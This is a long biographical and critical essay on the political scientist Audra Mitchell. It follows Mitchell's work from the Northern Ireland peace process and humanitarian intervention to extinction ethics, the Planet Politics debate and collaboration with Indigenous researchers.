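# Audra Mitchell: career and work on conflict, extinction and global ethics

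## Peace, conflict and intervention, 2009 to 2014

Audra Mitchell is a scholar of International Relations (IR), the study of politics between and beyond states, including war, security and intervention. They hold the Canada Research Chair in Global Political Ecology at Wilfrid Laurier University and the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo, Ontario. Mitchell first studied the peace process in Northern Ireland, then humanitarian intervention and, from about 2014, extinction and the ethics of a damaged planet.

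According to Wilfrid Laurier University, Mitchell completed a PhD in Politics and International Studies at Queen's University Belfast in 2009, then spent a year at the University of St Andrews (2009-10) and five years at the University of York (2010-15). In 2015 Mitchell moved to the Balsillie School as CIGI Chair in Global Governance and Ethics, a post named after the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, and held it until 2018. Wilfrid Laurier University announced Mitchell's present chair on 16 November 2018 in *Three Laurier professors awarded prestigious Canada Research Chair positions*. It was a Tier 2 chair, for emerging researchers, which runs for five years and can be renewed once, so a first term would have ended around 2023. The university's profile is recent enough to advertise the audiobook of Mitchell's later book *Revenant Ecologies* and still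 names them as holder, so the chair seems to have been renewed. Mitchell was an associate professor in 2018, and Wilfrid Laurier University's *Audra Mitchell* now lists them as professor.

Two terms recur throughout this work. Structural violence is harm done by lasting social arrangements, such as colonialism or racism, rather than only by individual attackers. Conflict transformation is peace-building that tries to change the relationships and identities behind a conflict as well as stop the fighting. Two other terms appear in the later writing. The sixth mass extinction is the present loss of species, which many biologists compare with the five great extinctions in the fossil record. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential.

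### "Lost in Transformation"

Mitchell's early work grew out of Northern Ireland. The Troubles there set unionists, mostly Protestant, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, against nationalists, mostly Catholic, who wanted a united Ireland. Republican paramilitaries fought on the nationalist side and loyalist ones on the unionist side, and about 3,500 people died between the late 1960s and 1998. The 1998 Good Friday Agreement set up a power-sharing government, and peace-builders elsewhere came to treat it as a model. The European Union also funded community projects through its PEACE programmes, which sought to reconcile the two populations as well as to keep them from fighting.

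In *Conflict-in-Transformation*, Mitchell (2009) used those programmes as a case study. Mitchell argued that conflict transformation has its own ethos, and that peace-builders who apply it reshape a conflict into new forms. Mitchell calls the result "conflict-in-transformation", in deliberate contrast with "peace". The approach is partly phenomenological, meaning it starts from how a situation appears to the people living in it.

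In *Lost in Transformation*, Mitchell (2011) developed this suspicion into a general theory. Jesperson (2011), then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, sets out the book's argument in *Book Review*. It begins by distinguishing conflict from violence, which peace-builders tend to conflate. Groups can be in conflict without violence, for instance when they fight elections. Mitchell thinks the lack of any such outlet is dangerous: an "inability to conflict is most likely to foster violence, rather than conflict itself".

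Mitchell uses "world" to mean the shared setting of relations, meanings and practices in which a group lives. There are many worlds, and a group can lose its own, which people experience as a severe threat. If they can push back, for example by voting or marching, they can defend their world and live alongside others who are defending theirs. Mitchell holds that violence results when nothing they do can stop the destruction.

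The designers of a peace process assume that conflict leads to violence, so they try to dampen conflict while also asking people to change who they are and how they relate to old enemies. Dampening conflict takes away people's means of resisting those changes. Mitchell's chapter title "Irresistible Transformations" seems to use the adjective literally, to mean changes that nobody is in a position to resist. Such a process can produce the violence it is meant to prevent, and Mitchell thought that Northern Ireland's peace process had done so.

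In the passage that Jesperson quotes, Mitchell writes that the destruction of a world, where people cannot resist it, "is manifested as violence". This can be read as a definition or as a prediction. If it is a definition, destroying a world is itself violent, even if no one fires a shot, and Mitchell can consistently say that peace-building can be an act of violence. If it is a prediction, people whose worlds are under irresistible threat will turn to force. Mitchell appears to mean both, since they also link the rise in attacks in Northern Ireland directly to the peace process. But the prediction could turn out to be false, while no count of bombings could refute the definition, so a reader who accepts the definition still needs a reason to accept the prediction.

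Mitchell proposes replacing peace-building with "plural world-building", which means creating the conditions in which several worlds can exist side by side without violence. Former enemies would continue to negotiate their relationship through non-violent conflict and would not have to come together in harmony. Outsiders would support them but no longer try to remake them.

In *Quality/control*, an article that appeared four months after the book, Mitchell (2011) rejects a reading of this work as a complaint about foreigners meddling in local life. Mitchell observed that scholars of peace-building tended to credit local people with whatever was good in everyday life and to blame international bodies for controlling it. The article tests this habit against two cases: threat in everyday Northern Irish life, which Mitchell calls "threatworks", and peace-building that works on the emotions in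 Bosnia-Herzegovina, where Mitchell interviewed aid workers and former officials in March 2010. On this account, power relations go beyond local people against international bodies, and the part of the book on former paramilitaries shows local leaders exercising a good deal of power.

### Long division and its remainders

Mitchell uses long division, which often leaves a remainder, as a metaphor for what happens inside an armed organisation when its leaders enter a peace process. The leaders, many of them former prisoners, acquire a new role as "ex-combatants" who can help to deliver the peace, but their value to governments and funders depends on how much of the organisation they can bring along. This puts them under pressure to "divide in" as many members as possible and gives them a reason to "divide out" anyone who threatens the process. The remainders are the people the process has excluded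 or silenced.

In Jesperson's account, the remainders become dangerous because of how others first treat them. They become "objects of radical violence intended either to integrate or eradicate them", so the first attacks may well come from their own former side. They have no place in the process where their arguments would count, and some respond with violence. This confirms everyone's view of them as a threat, and the pressure on them grows. Mitchell devotes a chapter to these "cycles of violence", after one on how the ex-combatant came to be and another on the dividing itself.

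A killing in 2010 suggests how the mechanism might work in practice. The Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist group that was supposed to be leaving violence behind, killed a well-known loyalist named Moffett on the Shankill Road in Belfast. The Independent Monitoring Commission, which reported on paramilitary activity, concluded that the group thought he had disregarded its standing, and that he had threatened some leading local figures. In Mitchell's terms, an organisation in transition had eradicated a remainder. Edwards and McGrattan (2011), who discuss the case in *Terroristic Narratives*, draw the simpler conclusion that the killing put in doubt whether loyalists were sincere about peace.

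The more usual explanation for violence after a settlement is spoilers, people who attack a peace because they want it to fail. *Northern Ireland*, a research page from the terrorism studies centre CSTPV at St Andrews, has a summary that still treats the threat of spoilers as a driving force in the region. The events of 2009 seemed to fit this explanation. That March, the Real and Continuity IRAs, two republican splinter groups that rejected the settlement, killed two soldiers and a police officer within days of each other, just after the chief constable had called the threat the highest in seven years. By the summer, Edwards and McGrattan report, MI5, the British domestic security service, was spending almost 15% of its budget on dissident terrorism. Most commentators saw the attacks as attempts to drag Northern Ireland back into the Troubles, but Mitchell saw them as another turn of a cycle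 that the peace process had helped to start. She added that explaining the attacks did not justify them.

### What would tell the two explanations apart

Edwards and McGrattan place the resurgence of republican violence particularly after 2007, when Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Provisional IRA, accepted the police. This timing fits both the spoiler explanation and Mitchell's, so it cannot settle which is right. Someone who blames spoilers could argue that opponents of the settlement now had more to wreck, while Mitchell could argue that the leadership had just finished separating out everyone who could not accept the police.

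Life histories would be better evidence. The monitoring commission noted that several key members of the Provisional IRA had "drifted" into dissident ranks. If they left because they rejected the deal and wanted to join a group that was still fighting, they were spoilers in the ordinary sense. If they took up arms again only after their old comrades had silenced or threatened them, Mitchell's account would be much better supported. Their own versions would need to be checked against other records, because people who have returned to violence have good reason to say they were driven to it. Comparing districts could also help. If Mitchell is right, there should have been more violence later where leaders pressed dissenters hard than where they left them alone. Long division has difficulty explaining recruits who were children in 1998, because they had never been in the organisation and so could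 not have been divided out of it. The broader claim about threatened worlds might cover them, but it is much harder to test.

One step in the argument has some support from other research. In *Integration or separation?*, McMullin (2012) used data from Liberia to argue that programmes which treat ex-combatants as a security threat stigmatise them and hinder their return to ordinary life. This is evidence that exclusion harms the people excluded, but not that they go back to killing.

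A more basic doubt is whether the Northern Irish process suppressed conflict at all. Smithey's *The State of Constructive Conflict in Northern Ireland* describes a transition from bloody conflict to political conflict, which the parties carry on through institutions and cultural contestation. Parties once at the extremes entered government without giving up their aims on the border. If Smithey is right, the settlement did much of what Mitchell recommends, and the criticism must be limited to narrower targets, such as the community programmes or the handling of dissenters inside the armed groups, on which the chapters of Mitchell's book do concentrate. Violence after 1998 would then be weak evidence against peace processes in general.

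Edwards and McGrattan were as sceptical of the official success story as Mitchell, who read a draft of their article, but they complained of nearly the opposite fault. They argued that governments and academics had included too many ex-paramilitaries and flattered them as peacemakers, while the state isolated constitutional moderates, namely the Ulster Unionist Party and the Social Democratic and Labour Party. This example is awkward for Mitchell because the process pushed the moderates to the margins and they did not take up arms. She could reply that they could still contest elections and so never lost the ability to conflict. That is a fair reply, but it depends on who counts as unable to resist, and dissident republicans could stand for election as well.

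The two sides nearly agree about the peace-building profession. Edwards and McGrattan write of a "peace consultancy industry". In *Outlines of Ulster*, Michely (2020) cites an article by Liam Kelly and Mitchell for the point that professional peace-building depends at least partly on general agreement that peace has not yet arrived.

Both reviews of the book were favourable. Jesperson thought its real strength lay in its treatment of relations within groups rather than between them, and accepted long division as a new way to approach the recent attacks. Lucheva's 2012 review, which shares the book's title, *Lost in Transformation*, presented plural world-building as a new ethos under which "more is consciously created in peace interventions than is inadvertently destroyed".

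Jesperson's one substantial reservation was that Mitchell's goal of several worlds side by side seems to imply that a divided society can never become harmonious. This runs against efforts, such as those in Bosnia and Herzegovina, to move beyond toleration to an integrated society. Jesperson said it would take more time to see which approach worked better. The objection is serious in Northern Ireland, where most children still attend schools of their own community and walls separate some neighbourhoods. Supporting plural worlds there could in practice mean paying to keep people apart. Mitchell's argument does not strictly require that, since it allows worlds to change, and even merge, so long as their members can fight the change and lose peacefully. It does exclude integration as a target that outsiders set in advance. Whether such a divided society would ever integrate without anyone setting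 that target is an empirical question, and the theory gives no particular reason for optimism.

### "International Intervention in a Secular Age"

In *International Intervention in a Secular Age*, Mitchell (2014) turned from one peace process to intervention in general, meaning the military and humanitarian action that outsiders take in other people's wars. The title echoes *A Secular Age* (2007), in which the philosopher Charles Taylor traced how belief in God became one option among several in the West. Mitchell had been citing Taylor since the 2009 article. Mitchell treats secularity as having its own beliefs about life, death and humanity's dominance over everything else, not just as an absence of religion. These beliefs guide practices that practitioners may regard as merely technical.

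According to the summary of *International Intervention in a Secular Age*, intervention is meant to save lives but is also "an attempt to secure humanity's place in the universe". The reasoning seems to be that people who believe in an afterlife or a divine plan can make sense of a death through that belief, while a culture without such beliefs has to find the meaning of human life within life itself. Mass killing would then threaten more than its victims, because it suggests that human beings may not matter very much, and intervention would be partly a response to that fear. Mitchell argues that, paradoxically, trying to keep human life meaningful whatever the consequences contributes to dehumanization and so undermines the purpose of intervening.

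Counting the dead is one of the practices Mitchell has in mind. Agencies count casualties to show that a war is serious enough to act on. But a total must treat every death as an equal unit and leave out whatever made it the death of this person, in this family and this world. The worry is reasonable, although it applies to only some of what counting does. Groups that record casualties have often gone on to publish names and circumstances. For victims whom no government wished to acknowledge, a figure was sometimes the first public sign that they had existed.

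Mitchell also applies the argument to an old puzzle in the study of intervention: states declare that human life is supremely valuable and then decline to risk their soldiers for it. The usual example is Rwanda in 1994. After Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent, and the Security Council cut the United Nations force while the genocide went on. If life is the highest value and nothing lies beyond it, the states' reluctance to risk soldiers reflects the same outlook as their declaration. Mitchell calls these patterns logics of killing and letting die.

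A simpler explanation for the reluctance is that elected governments fear how voters will react when soldiers are killed, especially in wars where no national interest is at stake. There would be evidence that secular beliefs also matter if governments with similar electoral worries but different beliefs about death behaved differently. The raw figures are only suggestive. Around 2014 the largest contributors of United Nations peacekeepers were Bangladesh, Pakistan and India, none of them secular in Mitchell's Western sense, but their governments also had financial and prestige reasons for sending troops. Much Western humanitarianism also has religious roots, which complicates the comparison because some of what Mitchell calls secular may be Christian in origin.

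In both books, Mitchell argues that well-meaning outsiders do harm through what they are trying to achieve, and that they damage what gives people's lives meaning. In the 2014 book, she writes of peace-building that appropriates lives and deaths. Similarly, in the first book, a peace process takes over ex-combatants and assigns them a role.

Mitchell had, however, begun to undermine one of their own starting points. In 2011 they described the ability to create and sustain worlds as "an essential and unique facet of human life". By 2014 they saw the belief that humans stand apart from and above everything else as something that needed explaining, and as part of the problem with intervention. If that belief is doubtful, it is no longer obvious that only humans have worlds to lose.

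*Dr Audra Mitchell* (2013), published by the Independent Social Research Foundation (ISRF), which made Mitchell a fellow for 2014-15, describes a project on the ethical dilemmas that nonhumans raise in security. The project was to cover how analysts judge harm and threat, how outsiders respond to crises, and peace-building and reconstruction afterwards. It therefore returned to most of the subjects of Mitchell's two books, this time considering nonhumans. It drew on posthumanism, a family of theories that deny that humans are separate from other beings or are the only ones that count in ethics and politics. In July 2014 Mitchell, by then a senior lecturer at York, brought the subject to a wider audience in a guest post for an international relations blog, *Dispatches from the Robot Wars; Or, What is Posthuman Security?* (2014).

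## The turn to extinction, 2014 to 2018

After writing two books about the harm that outsiders do to people's worlds, Mitchell began in 2014 to ask who besides humans belongs to those worlds. ISRF lists the concept of humanity, intervention and large-scale harm as three themes in Mitchell's research up to then. Extinction relates to all three because it is a large-scale harm, conservationists intervene to stop it, and humans may be among its victims.

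### What a world consists of

In *Only human?*, Mitchell (2014) drew on the anthropologist Carolyn Nordstrom, who studied how Mozambique's civil war had affected people. Nordstrom's respondents described mutilation and killing, but their stories did not centre on bodily suffering. They also mourned gathering places, daily routines of planting and eating, their animals, and ancestors whose spirits they believed lived in the land. A casualty list would include almost none of these losses. Mitchell concluded that the war had destroyed a world, much of which was not human.

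This definition comes from the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, for whom a world is a way in which different beings exist together, each being what it is through its relations with the others. In Nancy's words, "we would not be 'humans' if there were not 'dogs' and 'stones'". If an oil company poisons a farmer's land, the farmer may be uninjured, and may even get a fair price for the land, but can no longer live as a farmer there. The harm lies in the farmer's broken relation with the land as much as in the farmer or the soil.

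The main doctrine Mitchell criticises is human security, which the United Nations Development Programme promoted from 1994 and which puts the safety of individual people at the centre of international politics. It includes water, crops and forests as supplies for people. A policy could therefore achieve "environmental security" while wrecking most of what Nordstrom's respondents mourned.

Mitchell considers several ways of widening the doctrine and finds each incomplete. Some philosophers would extend rights to any animal with goals, and the political theorist Robyn Eckersley has suggested that outsiders might even use force to stop people from wiping out a species. Such proposals still count only some beings, and they add up harms as if each being suffered separately. The "new materialists", who hold that things such as electricity grids help cause events, describe worlds better. But they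 have little to offer a government facing a nuclear meltdown, because they treat every disaster as unique, so every response must be worked out anew. Mitchell also doubts that humans can stop valuing things from a human point of view, and so accepts a "weak anthropocentrism", in which humans do the valuing but may value a river for reasons other than its usefulness.

Mitchell combines these elements into a new category of harm called mundicide, the destruction of a world. Anyone who uses the category has to show that a world has been destroyed, but does not have to decide beforehand which beings can belong to one. Mundicide can occur without a guilty party or intention, and Mitchell did not design it as a crime for courts to try.

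Mitchell's test case is the oil pollution in north-eastern Ecuador, where Texaco, which Chevron later bought, left toxic waste in more than 900 unlined pits. In 2011 an Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay $18.2 billion. Mitchell objects that the court treated the loss as damage that money could repair, although five Indigenous groups had lost some or all of their territory and dispersed. Yet the award included funds to bring back native species and rebuild the communities' cultural life, so the judges did not treat the loss only as damage to property. It is hard to say what a judge who accepted mundicide would have ordered instead. The case also became a weaker example in March 2014, weeks after the article came out, when a US federal judge ruled that the plaintiffs' side had won the judgment through fraud and bribery. Mitchell had taken figures on the pollution from an article that one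 of the plaintiffs' lawyers co-wrote. The ruling did not settle whether Texaco had polluted the forest, and Mitchell's conceptual point does not depend on the size of the award.

A harder problem is how to tell a destroyed world from a changed one. In the 2011 book, Mitchell considered a change violent if the people undergoing it had no means of resisting. This test no longer works once worlds include nonhumans such as forests, which cannot protest or vote. In the July 2014 blog post on posthuman security, Mitchell conceded that it was almost impossible to separate harm from change, for instance in evolution. Extinction may have appealed to Mitchell as a subject partly because it is clearly not a temporary disturbance.

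### Posthuman security

Mitchell used "posthuman security" as an umbrella term for the work of a group of scholars who first met at a workshop in York. Some studied animals in war or attacks on cities, while others studied robots or the security of ecosystems. They agreed that security involves more than protecting human lives and bodies, but agreed on little else. In *‘Posthuman Security’*, an essay whose first version appeared in January 2016, Mitchell (2017) reports their disagreements from a participant's point of view.

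At a conference in Sicily in 2015, speakers disagreed about the place of humans in IR. Some held that anything short of removing human-centred thinking from the field would reproduce liberal capitalism. Others thought this impossible and undesirable, and Mitchell sympathised with them. Mitchell now preferred the phrase "reflexive anthropo-centredness", meaning an awareness of how one has come to count as human and of what follows from it. Rafi Youatt, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, doubted positions of this kind. In E-IR's *Anthropocentrism and the Politics of the Living*, he observed that materialist theories often end up treating people as "walking assemblages" of things, so that we care about the assemblages because we care about the people. If so, these theories still put humans at the centre.

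The group also disagreed about whether security was worth keeping as an aim. To secure something usually means to hold it steady, and worlds cannot be held steady. Extending security to nature could also bring more of nature under management. Mitchell's example is the "biodiversity derivative", a proposed financial instrument for protecting endangered species that would let investors put a price on their survival. Mitchell suggested that the whole line of thought might be called "post-human post-security".

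By this point little remained of the original plan. The fellowship project had promised a framework to help security actors respond to nonhumans in wars and disasters, but the 2016 essay praises the discussions for their "stubborn resistance to resolution". The essay would not help a relief engineer choose between sending water to a refugee camp and saving a dying wetland. In *Only human?* Mitchell had made much the same complaint about the new materialists.

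Mitchell tried out many of these ideas on a blog, *Worldly*, which was already running in July 2014 as *Worldly IR*. Mitchell reposted the July 2014 piece there, and the later essay opens with two of its sentences almost unchanged. *The meaning of extinction?*, a post on the blog, linked to a discussion on Australian public radio between Mitchell and Thom van Dooren, a philosopher who studies endangered birds. They talked about the violence involved in conservation, the challenge that mass extinction poses to global ethics, and the difference between extinction and death. That difference became the main subject of Mitchell's best-known article of the period.

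### Extinction and death

In *Is IR going extinct?*, published online in 2016 and in print in 2017, Mitchell used the distinction to criticise the whole discipline. She argues that IR is concerned above all with survival but has no framework for extinction. When its scholars have approached the subject, through Cold War ideas such as nuclear winter and "omnicide" (the killing of everyone), they have treated extinction as the most extreme form of death. Mitchell calls this a category mistake. The standard example is a visitor who has seen every college in Oxford and then asks where the university is.

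Mitchell seems to reason that death is part of how a species lives, because the species continues as individuals die and others are born. Extinction, on this reasoning, removes the form of being within which those births and deaths took place, so no number of deaths amounts to extinction. In Martin Heidegger's terms, which Mitchell uses, death is "ontic" because it concerns particular beings, while extinction is "ontological" because it concerns whether a way of being exists at all.

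The passenger pigeon illustrates the difference between the deaths of a species' members and its extinction. Hunters in nineteenth-century North America killed these birds by the million, yet the species survived for decades. It became extinct when the last known pigeon, Martha, died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914, apparently of old age. Arguably the pigeons' world had disappeared earlier, when too few were left to form the enormous flocks in which they had lived. A species could also become extinct without any early deaths if all its members became infertile and lived out full lives.

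So the distinction holds, at least as an account of what is lost, but it explains less about how the loss happens. Extinction still comes about through deaths that births do not replace, and anyone who prevents enough of those deaths prevents the extinction. Some writers on nuclear war also probably did not make the mistake. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), one of the most widely read books on the subject, the journalist Jonathan Schell separated the deaths of everyone alive from a "second death", the loss of all the generations that would never be born.

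Unlike Schell's version, Mitchell's applies to every form of life, and others in the field share this view. Van Dooren (2026), following the philosopher Vinciane Despret, writes in *The Philosophy of Extinction* that "it is an entire world that is lost in extinction". He gives the example of snails, which live among chemical sensations that humans can hardly imagine.

Taken alone, the distinction strengthens the case for preventing extinction, because there is something to save beyond the individual lives. Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion about humans in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent.

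The difficulty lies in the politics that Mitchell builds on the distinction. Mitchell draws on the geographer Nigel Clark, who points out that humans owe their existence to earlier forms of life, most of them extinct, and to physical forces that operate regardless of them. Mitchell therefore treats existence as a gift and proposes that people be grateful for it instead of struggling to secure it at all costs. They should also be open to new worlds, which in the essay on posthuman security may include welcoming beings that "endanger existing forms of human life".

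Gratitude for a gift is normally a reason to look after it, which gives Mitchell a good answer to a mining company that uses this argument to defend present extinctions. The company could say that the extinction of the dinosaurs made room for mammals, so we should be grateful in advance for whatever follows the current losses. The diversity of life also took millions of years to recover after earlier mass extinctions, so nobody alive today would see what replaces a lost coral reef.

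Mitchell's treatment of humans and other forms of life remains unbalanced. The article treats the loss of other forms as irreparable, but asks readers to contemplate the end of their own with some composure. If every form of being is irreplaceable, the human one is too. The ethic of gratitude is most convincing as a limit on what people may do to others in order to survive. It gives little guidance on how much effort human survival deserves. That question comes up again in Mitchell's later attack on writing about existential risk, though in this article Mitchell still uses such writing as evidence that human extinction is a real possibility.

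### Which losses count

A count of species is a poor measure of extinction if each extinction is the loss of a world. In *Beyond Biodiversity and Species*, also from 2016, Mitchell argued that scientists and the public focus too narrowly on "species" and "biodiversity", and that extinction has other subjects: humanity, "unloved" creatures, and beings that are absent or outside any relation. Each raises its own ethical problems. Simangan (2023), in *How should IR deal with the "end of the world"?*, takes Mitchell's main point to be that the usual discussion of extinction focuses on counting lost species and ignores the variety of subjects that will go extinct or that extinction will produce.

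The California condor shows why unloved species need separate attention. When conservationists took the last wild condors into captivity in the 1980s, they treated the birds for parasites, and a louse that may have lived only on them seems to have disappeared. Few people mourned the louse, though anyone who values species equally should have objected. Campaigns protect what donors find beautiful or useful.

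Absent beings are more of a problem for Mitchell's own theory. Many species vanish before anyone has described them. If harm lies in broken relations, and humans had no relation with a deep-sea worm that nobody ever saw, it is not obvious what humans should grieve for. The worm had relations with other creatures, but humans have to take those on trust. Mitchell seems to have seen the problem, since the list includes such beings.

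Mitchell also holds that such ignorance is structural, resulting from how people organise knowledge as well as from unfinished fieldwork. Youatt partly agrees, but adds that colonial governments and modern agriculture have studied nonhuman life very intensively, so "blindness" is not quite accurate. Knowing more about a species has often been a step towards using it. A replacement for "biodiversity" would have to address both problems, and Mitchell later proposed one, called (bio)plurality.

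### "Planet Politics" and its critics

Mitchell also joined four colleagues in a much more practical project, *Planet Politics* (Burke, Fishel and colleagues, 2016), a manifesto written "from the end of IR". They argue that IR, both as a discipline and as a set of institutions, cannot give a clear view of the planet because it treats everything in terms of states and the bargains that states will accept. They contrast it with the work of Earth system scientists, who study the climate, oceans and living things as one system and propose safe limits for nine global processes. These limits concern physical thresholds, which diplomats cannot change by compromise. One limit is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and the level had already passed 400.

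The charge is strong but too general. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came out of ordinary bargaining between states, and it worked. Burke and colleagues partly concede this when they put ozone depletion among the problems that standard agreements can manage, because its causes were few and easy to locate. Their complaint is much more persuasive for climate change and extinction, which have many causes spread through the whole economy.

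They propose a Coal Convention, modelled on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, that would ban mining and burning coal, which produced 43% of global emissions in 2013. A new offence, "crimes against biodiversity", would cover avoidable activities that gravely harm species or ecosystems, and the law might treat a community of dolphins as it now treats a nation or ethnic group. An Earth System Council would act and give warnings much as the UN Security Council does, but it would decide by majority vote, and its members would represent states, scientists, major ecosystems and groups of species. The Amazon basin or the Pacific Ocean might also have the status of a nation in the UN General Assembly.

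The manifesto's later sections restate Mitchell's argument that extinction is not death on a larger scale, and add that mass extinction is more than a sum of species extinctions. Burke and colleagues write there that, according to the conservation group WWF, 52% of species had gone extinct between 1970 and 2010, but WWF had reported an average fall of 52% in the size of the vertebrate populations it tracked. They mistook a decline in numbers for extinction in the same passage where they warn against confusing the two. They also say that mass extinction entails a "comprehensive negation", although by their own definition it would leave up to a quarter of life forms in existence, as earlier mass extinctions did.

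David Chandler, a critic of humanitarian intervention, wrote the published response with Erika Cudworth and Stephen Hobden, who had taken part in the York workshop on posthuman security. *Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Liberal Cosmopolitan IR* calls the programme "dangerously authoritarian and deeply depoliticising" and argues that it revives the liberal internationalism of the 1990s, with ecosystems in place of the victims of human rights abuses. Its authors argue that a council modelled on the Security Council would never coerce a powerful state, so enforcement would fall on weak ones. They add that treaties may not work either, since many drugs are controlled substances and the illegal trade in them is enormous. The criticism was uncomfortable for Mitchell because her *International Intervention in a Secular Age* had criticised interveners who act in the name of a universal value.

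Chandler and colleagues most sharply criticize the manifesto's statement that "we need not focus on who is responsible". They blame capitalism rather than humanity at large, so they prefer the term "Capitalocene" to "Anthropocene", the name for a proposed geological epoch of human dominance. The manifesto's statement is hard to defend, especially in a text that proposes new criminal offences. But the critics overstate their case when they say that the manifesto ignores global inequality. It describes a world "fractured by inequalities" and agrees with the writer Naomi Klein that the real problem behind coal is capitalism.

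Their alternative, a "Non-Manifesto", relies on change from below. They point to communities that humans already form with other species, such as dog walkers in Britain and Brazilian fishers who work with dolphins. These examples show that people can live with animals without exploiting them. It is less clear how such communities would bring about larger changes, such as closing coal-fired power stations.

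*Defending planet politics* (Fishel, Burke and colleagues 2018), the reply by all five authors, defended their use of "Anthropocene" and rejected the charge of an "occult liberal-imperialist agenda". It also pointed out, correctly, that the manifesto had explicitly called for resistance as well as governance, with reforms to environmental law as one of several lines of change.

They were less successful on the question of who speaks for the planet. The manifesto had said that the planet "is telling us" there are limits to human freedom, and Chandler and colleagues answered that the planet tells us nothing and is indifferent to our projects. The reply drew on several cosmologies in which the earth and its changes do communicate. Even if they do, somebody has to interpret the message, and people will disagree about it. A delegate for the Pacific Ocean would be a person chosen by other people,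 and none of the five proposed a way of choosing that would satisfy a sceptic about elite rule.

In the essay on posthuman security, Mitchell had already written that posthumanists owed an "unacknowledged debt to Indigenous philosophy". Mitchell cited their collaborator Zoe Todd, who had argued that scholars were presenting old Indigenous ideas about relations between beings as new discoveries. Mitchell added that their own research on extinction now involved thinking with Indigenous writers, artists and activists.

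## Work with Indigenous researchers and "Revenant Ecologies", 2018 to 2024

In May 2017, Zoe Todd and Mitchell won a $25,000 grant to study what Aboriginal knowledge systems in Canada could contribute to research on the extinction crisis, according to Carleton University's *Congratulations to Zoe Todd* (2017). ISRF had funded a workshop on the subject in 2016. Mitchell's proposal, *Mass Extinction*, set out to "criticize, decolonize and pluralize" ideas of extinction that came only from Western science, using Indigenous thought from places including the Arctic, Hawai'i and Madagascar. Mitchell objected to programmes that collect Indigenous knowledge only to improve a gene bank or conservation plan designed by others.

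Mitchell's work with Indigenous researchers was a change of method. For the fellowship of 2014-15, according to ISRF, Mitchell had borrowed the French sociologist Bruno Latour's term "actants" for beings that can together change events without having intentions. The articles on extinction had relied on Nancy and Heidegger. In many of the Indigenous accounts Mitchell studied, animals and plants are much more than actants, because they can make agreements with people and hold people to them. The Nishnaabeg writer Leanne Betasamosake Simpson, whom Mitchell cites, retells a story in which the deer, moose and caribou leave because hunters have been wasting their meat. The hungry people go after them, listen to their complaint and agree to a treaty, and the animals come back.

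On this view, extinction happens when people break the laws and treaties that bind them to other beings. Mitchell contrasted it with the dominant scientific account, in which species disappear as an unintended result of otherwise desirable activities such as farming. The two accounts imply different remedies. If extinction is a side effect, experts can manage the remaining species while the economy carries on, but if it comes from a broken relationship, somebody has to repair that relationship, and captive breeding will not be enough. Symons and Garlick, in *Introduction to the special issue Tracing geographies of extinction*, cite Mitchell among the writers who have argued that the stories people tell matter because they frame both the problem and the possible responses.

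Mitchell came to explain extinction mainly through structural violence, above all colonialism. The North American buffalo is a strong example. Hunters reduced the herds from tens of millions to about a thousand or fewer in the nineteenth century, and some American officers welcomed the slaughter because it forced the Plains nations onto reservations, so it is hard to call the destruction unintended. But colonialism cannot be the cause of every extinction. The Polynesian settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction long before Europeans arrived. Mitchell could reply that Māori also developed rules such as rāhui, a temporary ban on taking food from a place, and that colonisation weakened them. Colonialism would then be a cause of the present scale of loss, which is easier to defend than the claim that it is the cause of extinction in general.

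### The Creatures' Collective

Mitchell pursued this work with the Creatures' Collective, which they co-founded, according to the Planet Politics website. *Living protocols* (Jacobs, Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a transnational group of Indigenous and non-Indigenous scholars, activists, artists and communities. Norma Jacobs is an elder of the Cayuga, one of the Haudenosaunee nations. She and Mitchell wrote the paper with Timothy Leduc, Noah Theriault and June Rubis, a Bidayuh researcher from Sarawak in Malaysian Borneo, who with Mitchell edited a special issue of the journal *Social & Cultural Geography*.

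In this work, a protocol is a rule for how to approach another being, such as thanking it before taking anything. *Replanting a Tree of Peace*, a chapter in the collection *Extinction and Religion*, gives an example of how Jacobs teaches. In May 2018 a windstorm uprooted a white pine that the chapter's author had visited for years. Jacobs advised them to go back, offer thanks and listen for what the tree could still teach. She holds that extinction and climate change come from broken protocols, and that people who treat everything as a resource "lose that sense of what is sacred". A forester could have learned other things from the tree, such as its age and why its roots gave way, but Jacobs's practice does not really compete with the forester's because it aims to change how the visitor behaves.

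Rubis told Mongabay, in *Recovering conservationist* (2018), that most orangutan conservation failed to accommodate the complex ties between Indigenous peoples and the apes. She also concluded that most conservationists unfairly blamed Indigenous peoples for orangutan deaths, which discouraged communities from helping to protect the animals. With Theriault, she then wrote "Concealing protocols" (2019), which the University of Sydney lists in *Introducing new postdoctoral research fellow June Rubis* (2020). The article's subtitle refers to "the dilemmas of visibility". One such dilemma is presumably that a community that shows outsiders how it cares for a forest may win their support but may also invite their control.

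Wilfrid Laurier University reports that a recent partnership supported research projects in 19 Indigenous communities in Canada, Australia, the United States, Malaysia and the Philippines. The projects were based in the communities and on their land. The university does not describe the projects individually or say what the communities gained, so the partnership's results are hard to judge.

Mitchell is a settler of Ukrainian and British descent, and Todd's complaint about scholars who present Indigenous ideas as new discoveries could apply to this research. Joint authorship partly answers that complaint, and Jacobs's name comes first on *Living protocols*.

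### Who is dying, and because of whom

In *Extinction*, a short entry for a lexicon of the Anthropocene, Theriault and Mitchell (2020) apply the new approach to "The Uninhabitable Earth", a 2017 magazine article by the journalist David Wallace-Wells about the worst that climate change might do. Wallace-Wells warned that "so much more dying is coming". Theriault and Mitchell ask who exactly is dying, and who is making the earth uninhabitable for them.

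Theriault and Mitchell find Wallace-Wells's conclusion most revealing, because he expects "we" will engineer our way out of a doomsday we engineered. They argue that the people who escape are probably modern Westerners, since the article addresses them. They call the genre "apocalypse porn" because its readers enjoy the thrill of destruction from a safe distance. The genre also places the catastrophe in the future, but they quote the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples already live in what their ancestors would have seen as a dystopia, without many of the plants and animals their ways of life depended on.

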